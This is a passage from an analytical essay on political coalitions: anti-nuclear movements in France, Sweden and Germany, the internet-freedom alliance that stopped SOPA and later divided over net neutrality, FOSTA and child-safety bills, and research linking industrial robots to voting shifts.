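The French movement was the first in Europe to draw large crowds, with about 15,000 people at a rally in 1971. French activists took part in the protests at Wyhl, and Koopmans and Duyvendak describe them as an early example for the Germans. In 1974, after the oil crisis, the French government announced a huge reactor programme. Opponents concentrated on Creys-Malville, near Lyon, where a consortium was building Superphénix, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used.

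About 20,000 people demonstrated at Creys-Malville, France, in July 1976. A year later between 40,000 and 60,000 came, and the protest ended in fighting in which a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young teacher. Ordinary supporters stayed away from later protests and a radical fringe became more violent, which kept still more people away. Brokdorf had seen serious violence too, but the German movement did not permanently lose its mass following.

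The best explanation for the difference is the position of the French left. The Communist Party, which won about a fifth of the national vote in 1978, supported nuclear power so long as the state owned the industry. So did the CGT, a union close to the party and the largest at Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, where many thousands of its members had secure jobs. The CFDT, a rival union, criticised the pace of the programme, and the Socialists were divided. In Kolb's account, which draws on the sociologist James Jasper, French parties argued mainly about who would own the industry and profit from it. This was a normal dispute between left and right, and as a result no major party questioned whether France should have reactors at all.

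The French Socialists had encouraged the anti-nuclear movement while they were in opposition. François Mitterrand became president in May 1981 and soon brought Communist ministers into the government. He cancelled the reactors planned for Plogoff, in Brittany, where residents had fiercely resisted them, but continued the rest of the programme almost unchanged. Kolb attributes his small cuts to an expected surplus of electricity. The movement had relied on the Socialists, and when they changed position in office, its supporters had no alternative party in parliament. Between 1975 and 1989, anti-nuclear protests drew about 9,000 participants per million inhabitants in France, compared with 26,000 in West Germany.

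French judges could normally overturn a nuclear plant's licence only for a procedural mistake, and opponents lost almost all the suits they brought against more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981.

The French Greens eventually made some gains through a pact with the Socialists, who agreed in 1997 not to run against them in some districts. The Greens won a few seats and a ministry, and the new government shut down Superphénix, twenty years after the march against it at Malville.

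### Sweden's referendum

In Sweden, the Centre Party, which had grown out of the farmers' movement, took up the anti-nuclear cause in the 1970s, so opponents did not need a new party. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976, and his coalition broke up two years later in a dispute over reactors. The Social Democrats resisted a referendum until the accident at Three Mile Island made the question hard to avoid.

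Swedes voted on 23 March 1980. There was no option to keep nuclear power for good.

| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase them out | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with more public ownership | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party, Communists and Christian Democrats | No more than the six reactors already running, closed within ten years | 38.7% |

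Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power split conservatives from liberals and put farmers and Christians on the same side as Communists. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor, but by 1985 all 12 planned reactors were operating, twice as many as at the time of the vote.

The promise did not last. Sweden closed two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005, but in June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Activists had founded a Swedish Green party in 1981, partly out of disappointment with the referendum, and it first entered parliament in 1988. By then the established parties had reached a settlement on nuclear power, and the Greens were never as central to the issue as their German counterparts.

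Kitschelt classed Sweden among the states that were open to public demands and able to change policy in response. This describes the referendum well but explains the result less convincingly, since Sweden set a deadline thirty years away for ending nuclear power and then abandoned it.

### Do institutions explain the difference?

Scholars disagree, however, about which states are open. Kolb scored 18 countries on features such as federalism, a second chamber, strong courts and the use of referendums, and found West Germany among the most open and Sweden relatively closed. Kitschelt had them the other way round, because he counted federalism and courts as obstacles to carrying out policy. Both would agree that German opponents of nuclear power could find a judge or a state government to slow a reactor down. But if a country's classification depends on how federalism is counted, the classification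 explains less than it seems to. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), also found the scheme too simple to account for the variety of groups and tactics in the United States, France and West Germany.

Kolb measured each movement's success as the share of the country's intended reactors that it prevented or shut down before Chernobyl. Openness made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did once he left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents had only to prevent a first reactor. Governments there had spent little and could give up cheaply, whereas countries with reactors already running had money and jobs at stake. The strength of the protest movement made no significant difference in either group.

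Conflict among the parties was the best predictor in both. Austria shows how such conflict can matter. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.47 to 49.53 per cent against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, although opinion had been fairly favourable. The Social Democratic government had called the vote expecting to win, but the leader of the conservative opposition publicly urged a "No". However, the result for all 18 countries is partly circular. Parties that fight over reactors are more likely to cancel some, but a movement that is winning also gives parties a reason to fight. In West Germany the environmental lists contributed to the conflict that Kolb treats as an opportunity for the movement.

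A country's energy supplies are another possible cause. West Germany had a great deal of coal and France had little, so Germany could more easily do without nuclear power. Coal supplied about half of Germany's electricity when the phase-out law passed, which must have made the decision easier. Yet Kolb found no meaningful link between dependence on imported energy in 1973 and the fate of nuclear programmes. Denmark imported a larger share of its energy than any other country in this table, which uses figures from Koopmans and Duyvendak, and it built no nuclear power stations.

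| Country | Planned nuclear share of electricity (1974 plan) | Actual share in 1988 | Opponents' lead in 1978 | Opponents' lead in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 12 points | 6 points |
| France | 68% | 70% | 2 points | –3 points |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 11 points | 19 points |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 26 points | 27 points |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | –32 points | 1 point |
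| Italy | 43% | 0% | –24 points | 46 points |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | –3 points | 49 points |

In 1978 the French were slightly more hostile to nuclear power than the Danes and much more hostile than the Italians, measured by the percentage who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion mostly followed policy, because people who could not stop the reactors came to accept them, while people whose government had abandoned reactors took that as proof of the danger. This is plausible for France but fits Italy badly, because Chernobyl had turned the Italian public against nuclear power before the government abandoned its reactors, following a referendum in November 1987. In Denmark, according to Kolb, the prime minister backed away from nuclear power in 1976 after seeing polls.

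State ownership may have mattered more than coal. It helped governments carry out their decisions, which is much of what Kitschelt meant by a strong state, but it did not determine what they decided. The French government could decide on a programme in 1974 and have a single state-owned utility order one standard design after another, and within a few years too much had been built to abandon. German utilities had to raise money and win permits plant by plant. The Swedish state also owned its country's largest utility, but it promised to close its reactors.

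Accidents alone cannot explain the differences, because all three countries experienced the same ones. But they do explain the timing of policy changes, which institutions cannot. Germany had the same constitution when it extended the lives of its reactors in October 2010 as when it voted to close them in June 2011, after Fukushima. In France, Fukushima led to a pact between Socialists and Greens in 2011 and, nine years later, to the closure of the two reactors at Fessenheim, near the German border. Accidents seem to have had the largest effect where a party was ready to use them.

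In Germany, proportional representation helped keep the Greens in parliament as an organised opponent of nuclear power during the many years when the issue was not in the news. They were still there in 1998, when the SPD needed a coalition partner. Countries did not need proportional representation to stop reactors, however. Denmark and the Netherlands stopped them without a strong Green party, and Austria did so by referendum.

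### Reactors in European politics in 2025 and 2026

Nuclear power in Germany has become a dispute between right and left. Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, has called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but his coalition agreement with the SPD included no plan to restart reactors. The Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026) reports that the far-right Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026 and that veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly opposed it. In June a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, responded to a study that promised a return within four years by arguing that it would cost more than it was worth. The owners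 have been dismantling the plants, which makes a restart harder each year.

France has moved further towards nuclear power. In 2023 parliament removed a rule that would have cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half, and the Communists voted for the change, as their predecessors would have in the 1970s. In June 2025 the National Assembly backed a proposal from the far-right National Rally to reopen the Fessenheim plant, but then rejected the bill containing it. A new reactor at Flamanville, many years late, reached full power that December. The government's energy plan of February 2026 includes six new reactors and an option for eight more.

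Sweden's parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors in May 2025, and a ban on uranium mining ended on 1 January 2026. The parties on the right passed the financing law. They included the Christian Democrats, who had campaigned in 1980 to close every reactor within ten years. The party's leader, Ebba Busch, was now promoting new reactors as energy minister.

Spain may be the next country to turn back toward nuclear power. Its Socialists halted five half-built reactors after winning office in 1982, and a later Socialist government planned to close the country's remaining reactors. In 2024, a representative of Spain's clean-energy companies told a Heatmap reporter to look at Germany, saying, "We are following them." On 29 November 2026, conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the general election. Heatmap's *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*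 (2026) notes that energy did not decide the vote.

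## Internet freedom: the alliance that stopped SOPA and why it divided

On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia shut down for a day to protest against two anti-piracy bills in the US Congress, and within two days the leaders of both chambers had shelved them. The alliance behind the protest included left-wing campaigners, Tea Party groups and several of the largest internet companies. Six years later those companies' trade association endorsed a bill that their former allies opposed. By 2026 Meta, Apple and Microsoft were backing a child-safety bill that the organisers of the blackout were trying to stop.

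### How the alliance formed

In March 1990, Secret Service agents looking for a stolen telephone-company document raided Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Texas, and took its computers and the draft of a role-playing game. That July, three men founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) to defend civil liberties on computer networks. Mitch Kapor had made a fortune from spreadsheet software, and John Gilmore had been an early employee of Sun Microsystems. John Perry Barlow was a Wyoming cattle rancher and former Republican county chairman who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead. The EFF backed the publisher's lawsuit over the raid, and in 1993 a federal judge awarded the company about $50,000.

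In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Whenever a call began, the chip sent out the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could collect the two halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

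Civil libertarians did not want the government to hold keys to private conversations. Software companies objected that foreign customers would hardly buy a product that American agencies could open. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the part of the message meant for the police. A user could try random substitutes, expect one to pass after about 65,000 attempts, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not open. Few people outside government bought phones with the chip, and the plan had failed by 1996.

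The allies soon quarrelled over a 1994 law that required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. The EFF's Washington office had helped negotiate a narrower version of the bill, but many supporters thought the EFF should have opposed it outright. Its policy director, Jerry Berman, left and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which worked more closely with companies and legislators.

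The Communications Decency Act of 1996 brought them back together. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for putting "indecent" material online where children could see it, an idea the Senate had supported by 84 votes to 16. When President Clinton signed it, thousands of website owners turned their pages black for 48 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, as did a group that included librarians, Apple and Microsoft. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules, which all nine justices thought at least partly unconstitutional.

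The Court left in place another part of the same Act, now known as Section 230, which Republican Chris Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden had written. Under Section 230, a website is generally not liable for what its users post, and it can remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. For the next twenty years, campaigners and companies could both defend the clause. Campaigners liked it because a site that could be sued over any comment would delete a great many of them, and companies liked it because it meant fewer lawsuits.

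### What SOPA and PIPA would have required

Section 230 does not cover copyright. A separate 1998 law required web hosts and search engines to remove a file or link when the copyright owner complained, but not to search for copies or block whole sites. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) describes that law as a settlement that the film and music industries then tried to extend. For about a decade, computer and telecoms businesses and civil-society groups held them to a stalemate.

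In September 2010 Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, introduced a bill against foreign piracy sites. Leahy introduced a successor, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), in May 2011. That October Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House.

The industries had a real problem, because an American court can do little to the owner of a foreign site that offers pirated films and ignores complaints. The bills therefore put duties on American companies. If the attorney general obtained a court order against a site, internet providers would have to stop directing customers to it, search engines would have to remove it from their results, and payment and advertising companies would have to stop doing business with it. SOPA as introduced also let a copyright owner cut off a site's payments and advertising just by sending a notice,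 though a later draft required a court order for that too.

Engineers objected most to the first duty. When someone types a web address, the provider's computer looks up the matching number in a directory, the domain name system, and the browser connects to that number. The bills would have made providers withhold the number. Anyone who knew it could still type it in, or use a foreign directory, so determined pirates would still reach blocked sites. Engineers were also adding digital signatures to the directory so that browsers could detect a forged or missing answer. To those browsers, a blocked site would look like an attack. Eighty-seven internet engineers warned the Senate in 2010 that the first bill risked splitting the directory into incompatible pieces.

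The bills' supporters included the film and record industries and the US Chamber of Commerce. Unions of actors, musicians, directors and stagehands joined the Teamsters in a statement supporting SOPA, because piracy threatened their members' pay. The Chamber estimated that piracy reduced annual output by $58 billion and eliminated more than 370,000 jobs. Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute disputed that estimate in January 2012, pointing out among other things that people who do not pay for a film spend the money on something else.

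### The blackout

Ron Wyden, by then a senator, used a Senate procedure called a hold to delay the first bill in 2010 and PIPA in 2011, which gave opponents more than a year to organise. David Segal and David Moon of Demand Progress, a left-leaning group, worked with Patrick Ruffini, a consultant to conservative campaigns who founded Don't Censor the Net. In December 2011 Wyden and Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman from California, introduced an alternative bill.

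Campaigners also pressured companies that supported SOPA. On 21 December 2011 the House Judiciary Committee published a list of corporate supporters, hoping to show that businesses backed the bill. The next day a user of the discussion site Reddit announced that he was moving 51 domain names away from Go Daddy, a registrar on the list, and urged others to do the same. Go Daddy withdrew its support a day later. Gamers put similar pressure on video-game companies.

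For the protest of 18 January, more than 2,000 Wikipedia contributors had taken part in the decision to black out the site. Reddit and thousands of smaller sites closed too, and Google put a link to a petition on its home page. The figures for Google's petition and for Wikipedia are those organisations' own counts:

| Action | Number | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on Demand Progress's petition against the 2010 bill | Over 300,000 | Benkler and colleagues |
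| Signatures on petitions to the White House, by mid-January 2012 | Over 50,000 | Benkler and colleagues |
| Signatures on Google's petition | Over 7 million | Google |
| People who looked up their representative through Wikipedia | Over 8 million | Wikimedia Foundation |
| People who phoned or emailed Congress on 18 January | Several million | Benkler and colleagues |

The figures cannot be added together, because many people probably did several of these things, and looking up a congressman is easier than calling him. But legislators noticed, and many took a public position against the legislation. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents among members before the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents the day after. Most of the new opponents had not previously declared a position. Hatch, who had introduced the original bill with Leahy, withdrew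 his support, as did several other senators who had sponsored PIPA. At least 11 of the 13 or so senators who came out against it that day were Republicans.

Some of that imbalance arose because Hollywood's donors and unions leaned towards the Democrats. Although the alliance crossed party lines, Republicans who dropped the bill therefore gave up less than Democrats who did.

### What the map of the debate shows

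To learn who had shaped the argument, Benkler, a Harvard law professor, and his co-authors collected 9,757 online stories about the bills, published between September 2010 and January 2012. They started with blogs and news sites already in their database, followed every link to find more stories that mentioned the bills, and repeated this until no new ones turned up. On their maps, each dot is a website, sized by how many of the other sites linked to it in a given week or month.

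Over the whole period, the technology blog Techdirt received 337 links, the EFF 315 and Reddit 281. The *Washington Post* got 86 and the *New York Times* 78. Specialist technology sites published about a third of all the stories. Benkler and colleagues found that widely read sites often drew attention to the work of obscure ones, a pattern they call an "attention backbone". Few sites linked directly to Sanchez's article on the $58 billion, for example, but Techdirt did, and then Reddit linked to Techdirt.

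Only thirty organisations or individuals took part in the debate in September 2010, and interest grew slowly until November 2011. More than 3,000 stories, about a third of the total, appeared in the week of the blackout. Both right-wing and left-wing blogs attacked the bills throughout.

Benkler and his co-authors reject the explanation that Google and Facebook simply came to Washington and out-lobbied Hollywood. They think the arguments came from an open public debate and the companies later amplified them. The EFF, Techdirt and a few law professors were attacking the bills a year before the big companies mobilised, which supports this view. However, the link maps leave out Twitter, Facebook, email and private meetings, so they cannot measure lobbying. A link also shows that one writer noticed another, but it is weak evidence that a senator did. The early critics probably supplied the case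 against the bills, and the large sites supplied most of the pressure. It is hard to tell from this evidence whether the critics could have won alone.

Benkler and his colleagues were cautious about how far their result would generalize. The opponents only had to block a bill, in a system with many places to block one, and people who spend their lives online cared about the subject. The researchers also wondered whether copyright was unusual in cutting across the parties.

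Activists tried to make the alliance permanent. In 2012 Fight for the Future, the group that had organised much of the protest, helped set up the Internet Defense League, a network of sites that would display banners when a new threat appeared. It had 30,000 members by 2013. In February 2014 more than 6,000 sites took part in a protest against the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed. Congress limited one surveillance programme the following year, but nothing like its 2012 reversal on SOPA happened again.

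### ACTA and the Pirate parties

European opponents of stricter copyright enforcement also won a victory that year. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty the United States, Japan and the European Union had negotiated, largely in secret, to set common enforcement standards. Its defenders said it would not change European law, but critics feared it would push internet providers to police their customers. Large crowds marched in Poland in January 2012, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification soon after his government had signed the treaty. The European Parliament, which had received a petition with 2.8 million signatures, rejected it on 4 July 2012 by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions.

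In Europe the cause also had its own political parties. Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006 to shorten copyright and protect privacy. In April 2009 a Stockholm court sentenced the people behind The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, to prison, and the party's membership grew rapidly. Seven weeks later the party won 7.1 per cent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament. In the national election of September 2010 it won less than 1 per cent.

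The German party rose further, helped by opposition to a 2009 law that would have made internet providers block websites with images of child abuse, using a secret list compiled by the police. More than 130,000 people signed a petition arguing that the authorities should delete such pages instead, and parliament repealed the law in 2011. That September the Pirates won 8.9 per cent in Berlin's state election. They entered three more state parliaments in early 2012, and one national poll put them at 13 per cent.

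The German Pirate Party won 2.2 per cent of the vote in the federal election of September 2013, below the 5 per cent threshold for entering parliament. Snowden's revelations, which included the tapping of German communications, had begun three months earlier, so German voters had rarely had better reason to worry about the internet. But the Pirates had spent the previous year quarrelling in public about personalities and whether elected members should be paid party officers, and they had little to say on the euro crisis. The Greens had passed the same threshold in 1983 with the support of feminists and peace activists as well as opponents of nuclear reactors. The Pirates had no comparable second group of voters, and the larger parties, including the Greens, could easily adopt their positions.

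Proportional representation let the Pirates enter parliament but was not enough to keep them there. The Czech Pirate Party is the main exception. It campaigned heavily against corruption, won almost 11 per cent of the vote in 2017 and joined a government in 2021.

### Net neutrality

The American alliance divided first over *net neutrality*, the rule that a company selling internet access must treat all traffic alike. Without it, a cable company could slow down a video service that competes with its own television channels, or charge the service for a faster connection. Carriers such as Verizon and Comcast argued that they had rarely done this, and that rules written for telephone monopolies would discourage them from investing in networks.

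Net neutrality initially had some support across party lines. In 2006 the Christian Coalition and Gun Owners of America joined the liberal group MoveOn in a campaign for it because they feared that a carrier might block their messages. Gun Owners of America left in 2010. Votes in Congress and on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, show how the parties divided on the issue.

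| Date | Decision | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | House amendment to put net neutrality into law | Rejected, 152–269 | 140–58 | 11–211 |
| April 2011 | House vote to cancel the FCC's rules of 2010 | Passed, 240–179 | 6–177 | 234–2 |
| February 2015 | FCC adopts stronger rules | Passed, 3–2 | 3–0 | 0–2 |
| December 2017 | FCC repeals them | Passed, 3–2 | 0–2 | 3–0 |
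| May 2018 | Senate vote to reverse the repeal | Passed, 52–47 | All in favour | 3–47 |

Almost 30 per cent of House Democrats voted against net neutrality in 2006, but 3 per cent did five years later. The Senate's 2018 vote had no effect because the House never took up the measure. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, again by 3 to 2, and a federal appeals court struck them down on 2 January 2025. The judges held that the law classes internet access as an "information service", which the FCC may not regulate like a telephone line. Six months earlier the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a later Democratic majority on the FCC could not easily bring the rules back by itself.

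Voters did not divide in the same way. In December 2017 researchers at the University of Maryland gave people arguments from both sides and then asked about the repeal of net neutrality. Eighty-three per cent opposed it, including three-quarters of Republicans. In Congress, net neutrality had followed the same path as railroad regulation in the 1880s, when members came to vote on a technical question with their usual allies. It fitted easily into the old argument between regulation and free markets.

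Mass participation also lost some of its force. The FCC received over 22 million public comments before it repealed net neutrality rules in 2017. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million opposing the repeal. Benkler and his co-authors had warned that paid campaigns might copy the methods of the 2012 SOPA protests.

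The companies' support for net neutrality was mixed. In August 2010 Google and Verizon jointly proposed rules that would have mostly exempted mobile networks. Netflix campaigned hard for net neutrality in 2014, when it was paying Comcast for a better connection. In 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, still supported net neutrality but said it was no longer Netflix's main battle, because "we're big enough to get the deals we want".

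### FOSTA-SESTA

The companies and the campaigners split openly over legislation against sex trafficking. Backpage, a classified advertising site, ran ads for prostitution, including some selling children, and courts had dismissed victims' lawsuits because of Section 230. In 2017 senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced SESTA, a bill to remove Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly helped sex trafficking. The final law combined SESTA with the House's version, FOSTA.

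The EFF argued that the bill would hurt small sites most. Site owners who could face prison or lawsuits over their users' posts would either delete anything to do with sex or stop checking posts to avoid knowing what was in them. Sex workers added that they would lose the online forums they used to screen clients. The bill's supporters answered that a law written to protect websites should not protect people who profited from selling children.

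The Internet Association, whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, at first opposed the bill but endorsed an amended text with a tighter definition of "knowing" in November 2017. The House passed the combined bill by 388 to 25 in February 2018. The Senate passed it by 97 to 2 in March, with only Wyden and Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican from Kentucky, voting against it. Without the companies, only the civil libertarians in both parties remained from the alliance of 2012.

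Craigslist, another classified site, closed its dating section within days of the vote. The law's benefits are harder to find. The FBI used existing laws to seize Backpage on 6 April, five days before Donald Trump signed the bill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal offence in one case.

### Child safety bills, 2022 to 2026

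Blumenthal then joined Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), first introduced in 2022. Both had co-sponsored the anti-piracy bills of 2011. The Senate version gives platforms a *duty of care*, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, compulsive use and depression. The Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in 2024, with Wyden, Paul and the Utah Republican Mike Lee voting against it. House leaders thought it threatened free speech and never held a vote.

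The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* sets out the objections to the bill, which are similar to those against FOSTA. A platform facing large fines for vaguely defined harms might remove material about being gay, or advice on healthy eating that could seem to promote an eating disorder. CDT, Berman's old organisation, said the bill would "create incentives for censorship". Supporters include parents whose children killed themselves after online bullying, and some have spent years negotiating the text. They argue that the law would change little without the duty of care.

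In June 2026 the House passed its own version inside a larger package. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports a vote of 267 to 117, narrowly above the two-thirds majority that the House's fast procedure required. Instead of a duty of care, platforms would need "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Prominent Democratic backers of the Senate bill had asked the House to wait because they thought its version was too weak, so some of the 117 probably voted no for the opposite reason to the civil libertarians.

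The technology blog Techdirt, a centre of the campaign against SOPA, attacked the House package too. The section on KOSA says that it does not require age checks, but Techdirt argued that the other sections would push sites into checking everyone's age anyway, which would reduce privacy.

Few large companies were on its side by then. Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) lists Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest as supporters of KOSA and says that Meta dropped its opposition that June. Meta had helped stop the bill in 2024. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) reports that Meta changed sides as part of a deal that would also have overridden state AI laws and made Apple's and Google's app stores check users' ages. Meta was also facing thousands of lawsuits from young users and their families. Claims Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for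 Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026) reported, from draft text seen by Reuters, that the company had lobbied for KOSA to include immunity from such claims.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate version in August. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the chairman counted 75 co-sponsors, three-quarters of the Senate. The two chambers still disagreed about the duty of care. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that by mid-November senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet enacted either version.

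### A common enemy, or companies that outgrew the cause?

One explanation for the division is that the allies agreed on little except that the government should not control what people could say or access online. If so, they should have split along their older political beliefs as soon as a bill raised a different issue. The other explanation is that the companies grew until they no longer needed the freedoms they had defended, in which case the companies should have left while the campaigners stayed together.

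Net neutrality fits the first explanation well. Cato opposed both SOPA and the FCC's rules because both meant government regulation of the internet. The EFF saw a carrier that could block websites as a threat, much as it saw the government. Issa and Wyden wrote the alternative to SOPA together but disagreed about net neutrality. The timing is even stronger evidence. House members were already voting almost entirely by party on net neutrality in April 2011, nine months before the blackout, so the alliance was divided on another question when it won its greatest victory. And in 2015 most large internet companies were on the EFF's side, so they cannot have caused the split over net neutrality.

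FOSTA and KOSA fit the second explanation better, because compliance takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If checking users' ages cost every platform $20 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion and half for a forum that takes in $40 million. In August 2026, after Meta settled with a group of states over harm to children, one of its officials reasoned much like Yandle's bootleggers, telling reporters that legislation would have been better because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules".

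But size alone explains less than it seems to. Google was already one of the world's most valuable companies in 2012, and it fought SOPA because the bill would have put duties on search engines. Meta was larger when it opposed KOSA in 2024 than Google had been in 2012. In 2026 Meta was offered a different deal, which included national rules on AI and a burden on its rivals' app stores, and by then the lawsuits had made doing nothing expensive. The companies seem to have followed their interests throughout, and for about fifteen years those interests matched the campaigners'.

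A later European fight supports this reading. In 2019 the European Parliament voted 348 to 274 to make platforms such as YouTube responsible for copyright material their users uploaded. The companies again faced the cost and again sided with the digital-rights groups. About five million people signed a petition against the measure, more than had signed against ACTA. But supporters had presented it as a way to make American technology giants pay musicians and newspapers, so the companies that had been useful allies in 2012 were now a reason to vote yes.

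## Industrial robots, AI at work and the parties

Since the 1990s, many factory workers in the United States and western Europe have lost jobs or pay to industrial robots. Many of the workers most at risk have changed how they vote, but they have not formed a coalition against robots. Most of those who switched moved to the radical right, which campaigns mainly on immigration and the nation.

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compare these workers with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1813. The government sent 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808. Ordinary workers could not vote then but can now, and a party that promised to slow automation would seem to have potential supporters. In a 2017 Pew survey, 58 per cent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs firms could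 replace with machines, even where the machines were better and cheaper.

### Who loses from a robot

Robots often hurt workers other than those who work beside them. *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022) reviews research showing that robots reduced factory jobs in Germany, but services added as many. People already working in a factory that bought robots generally kept their jobs, though at lower pay, while younger workers did not get hired. In France the firms that bought robots took on more staff, but their competitors shrank and the industry as a whole lost jobs. The United States did worse. According to research described in *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), each extra robot in a local labour market cut employment there by about six workers.

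A young man may not know that a car plant never hired him because a robot does the work, and he does not belong to the plant's union. The farmers who fought the railroads knew which company was charging them because it sent them a bill.

### How researchers measure exposure

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts robots by country and industry but not by town. Researchers therefore estimate a town's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's national increase in robots by the share of local workers in that industry, then adding the results.

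Suppose that over four years the number of robots per thousand workers rises by 20 in the car industry, by 1 in food processing and not at all elsewhere. Town A has 10 per cent of its workers in cars and 10 per cent in food, so its exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.1. Town B has 1 per cent in cars and 20 per cent in food, so its exposure is 0.01 × 20 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.4.

Town A would score 2.1 even if its own car plant had bought no robots. That makes the measure imprecise, but it also removes a source of error, because a plant's decision to automate may depend on local troubles that also affect votes.

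### Robots and the 2016 election

Frey and his co-authors calculated exposure to robots for 722 local labour markets covering the mainland United States, using the growth in robots from 2011 to 2015. They compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between Mitt Romney's run in 2012 and Donald Trump's in 2016. Counties with more exposure swung further to Trump. The pattern held when they allowed for education, race, age, unemployment, Chinese imports and the share of manufacturing jobs.

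The size of the effect is less certain. Among counties in the same state, with all these adjustments, one extra unit of exposure was associated with a swing to Trump about 0.5 points larger. Places that gained robots may also have had other problems, so Frey and colleagues recalculated exposure using each area's mix of industries in 1980, and the estimate rose to 1.3 points. A third version, based on robot adoption in ten European countries, was too imprecise to be useful with every adjustment included. The first two estimates imply that, in a county of average exposure, robots added between 0.4 and 1.1 points to the Republican swing, which was 5.9 points in the average county.

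That could still have mattered in an election as close as 2016. Using the larger estimate, Frey and colleagues calculated that if exposure to robots had grown 10 per cent less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, which Trump carried by 10,704 votes. If it had grown 95 per cent less, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 per cent of the vote. With the smaller estimate, the same calculation gives her only Michigan, and Trump still wins. There is fairly good evidence that robots helped Trump but only weak evidence that they won him the election.

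### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

Anelli and his co-authors measured exposure for individuals as well as regions. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone who drives a delivery van today might have worked on an assembly line if robots had not arrived. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs someone of the same age, sex and education would probably have had in the same region before robots arrived. They weighted each job by how easily a machine could do it, and multiplied the result by how fast the country was installing robots.

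Suppose a man without a degree would once have had an even chance of working in assembly, which scores 0.9 for ease of automation, or in a shop, which scores 0.3. His average score is 0.6. A woman with a degree, who would have had a 10 per cent chance of assembly work and a 90 per cent chance of teaching, which scores 0.1, averages 0.18. Exposure is this average multiplied by the pace of robot adoption, so the gap between them is 0.42 when the pace is 1 and 0.84 when it is 2. Age, sex and education predict radical-right voting regardless of robots, so the test is whether the gap in votes widens when the gap in exposure does.

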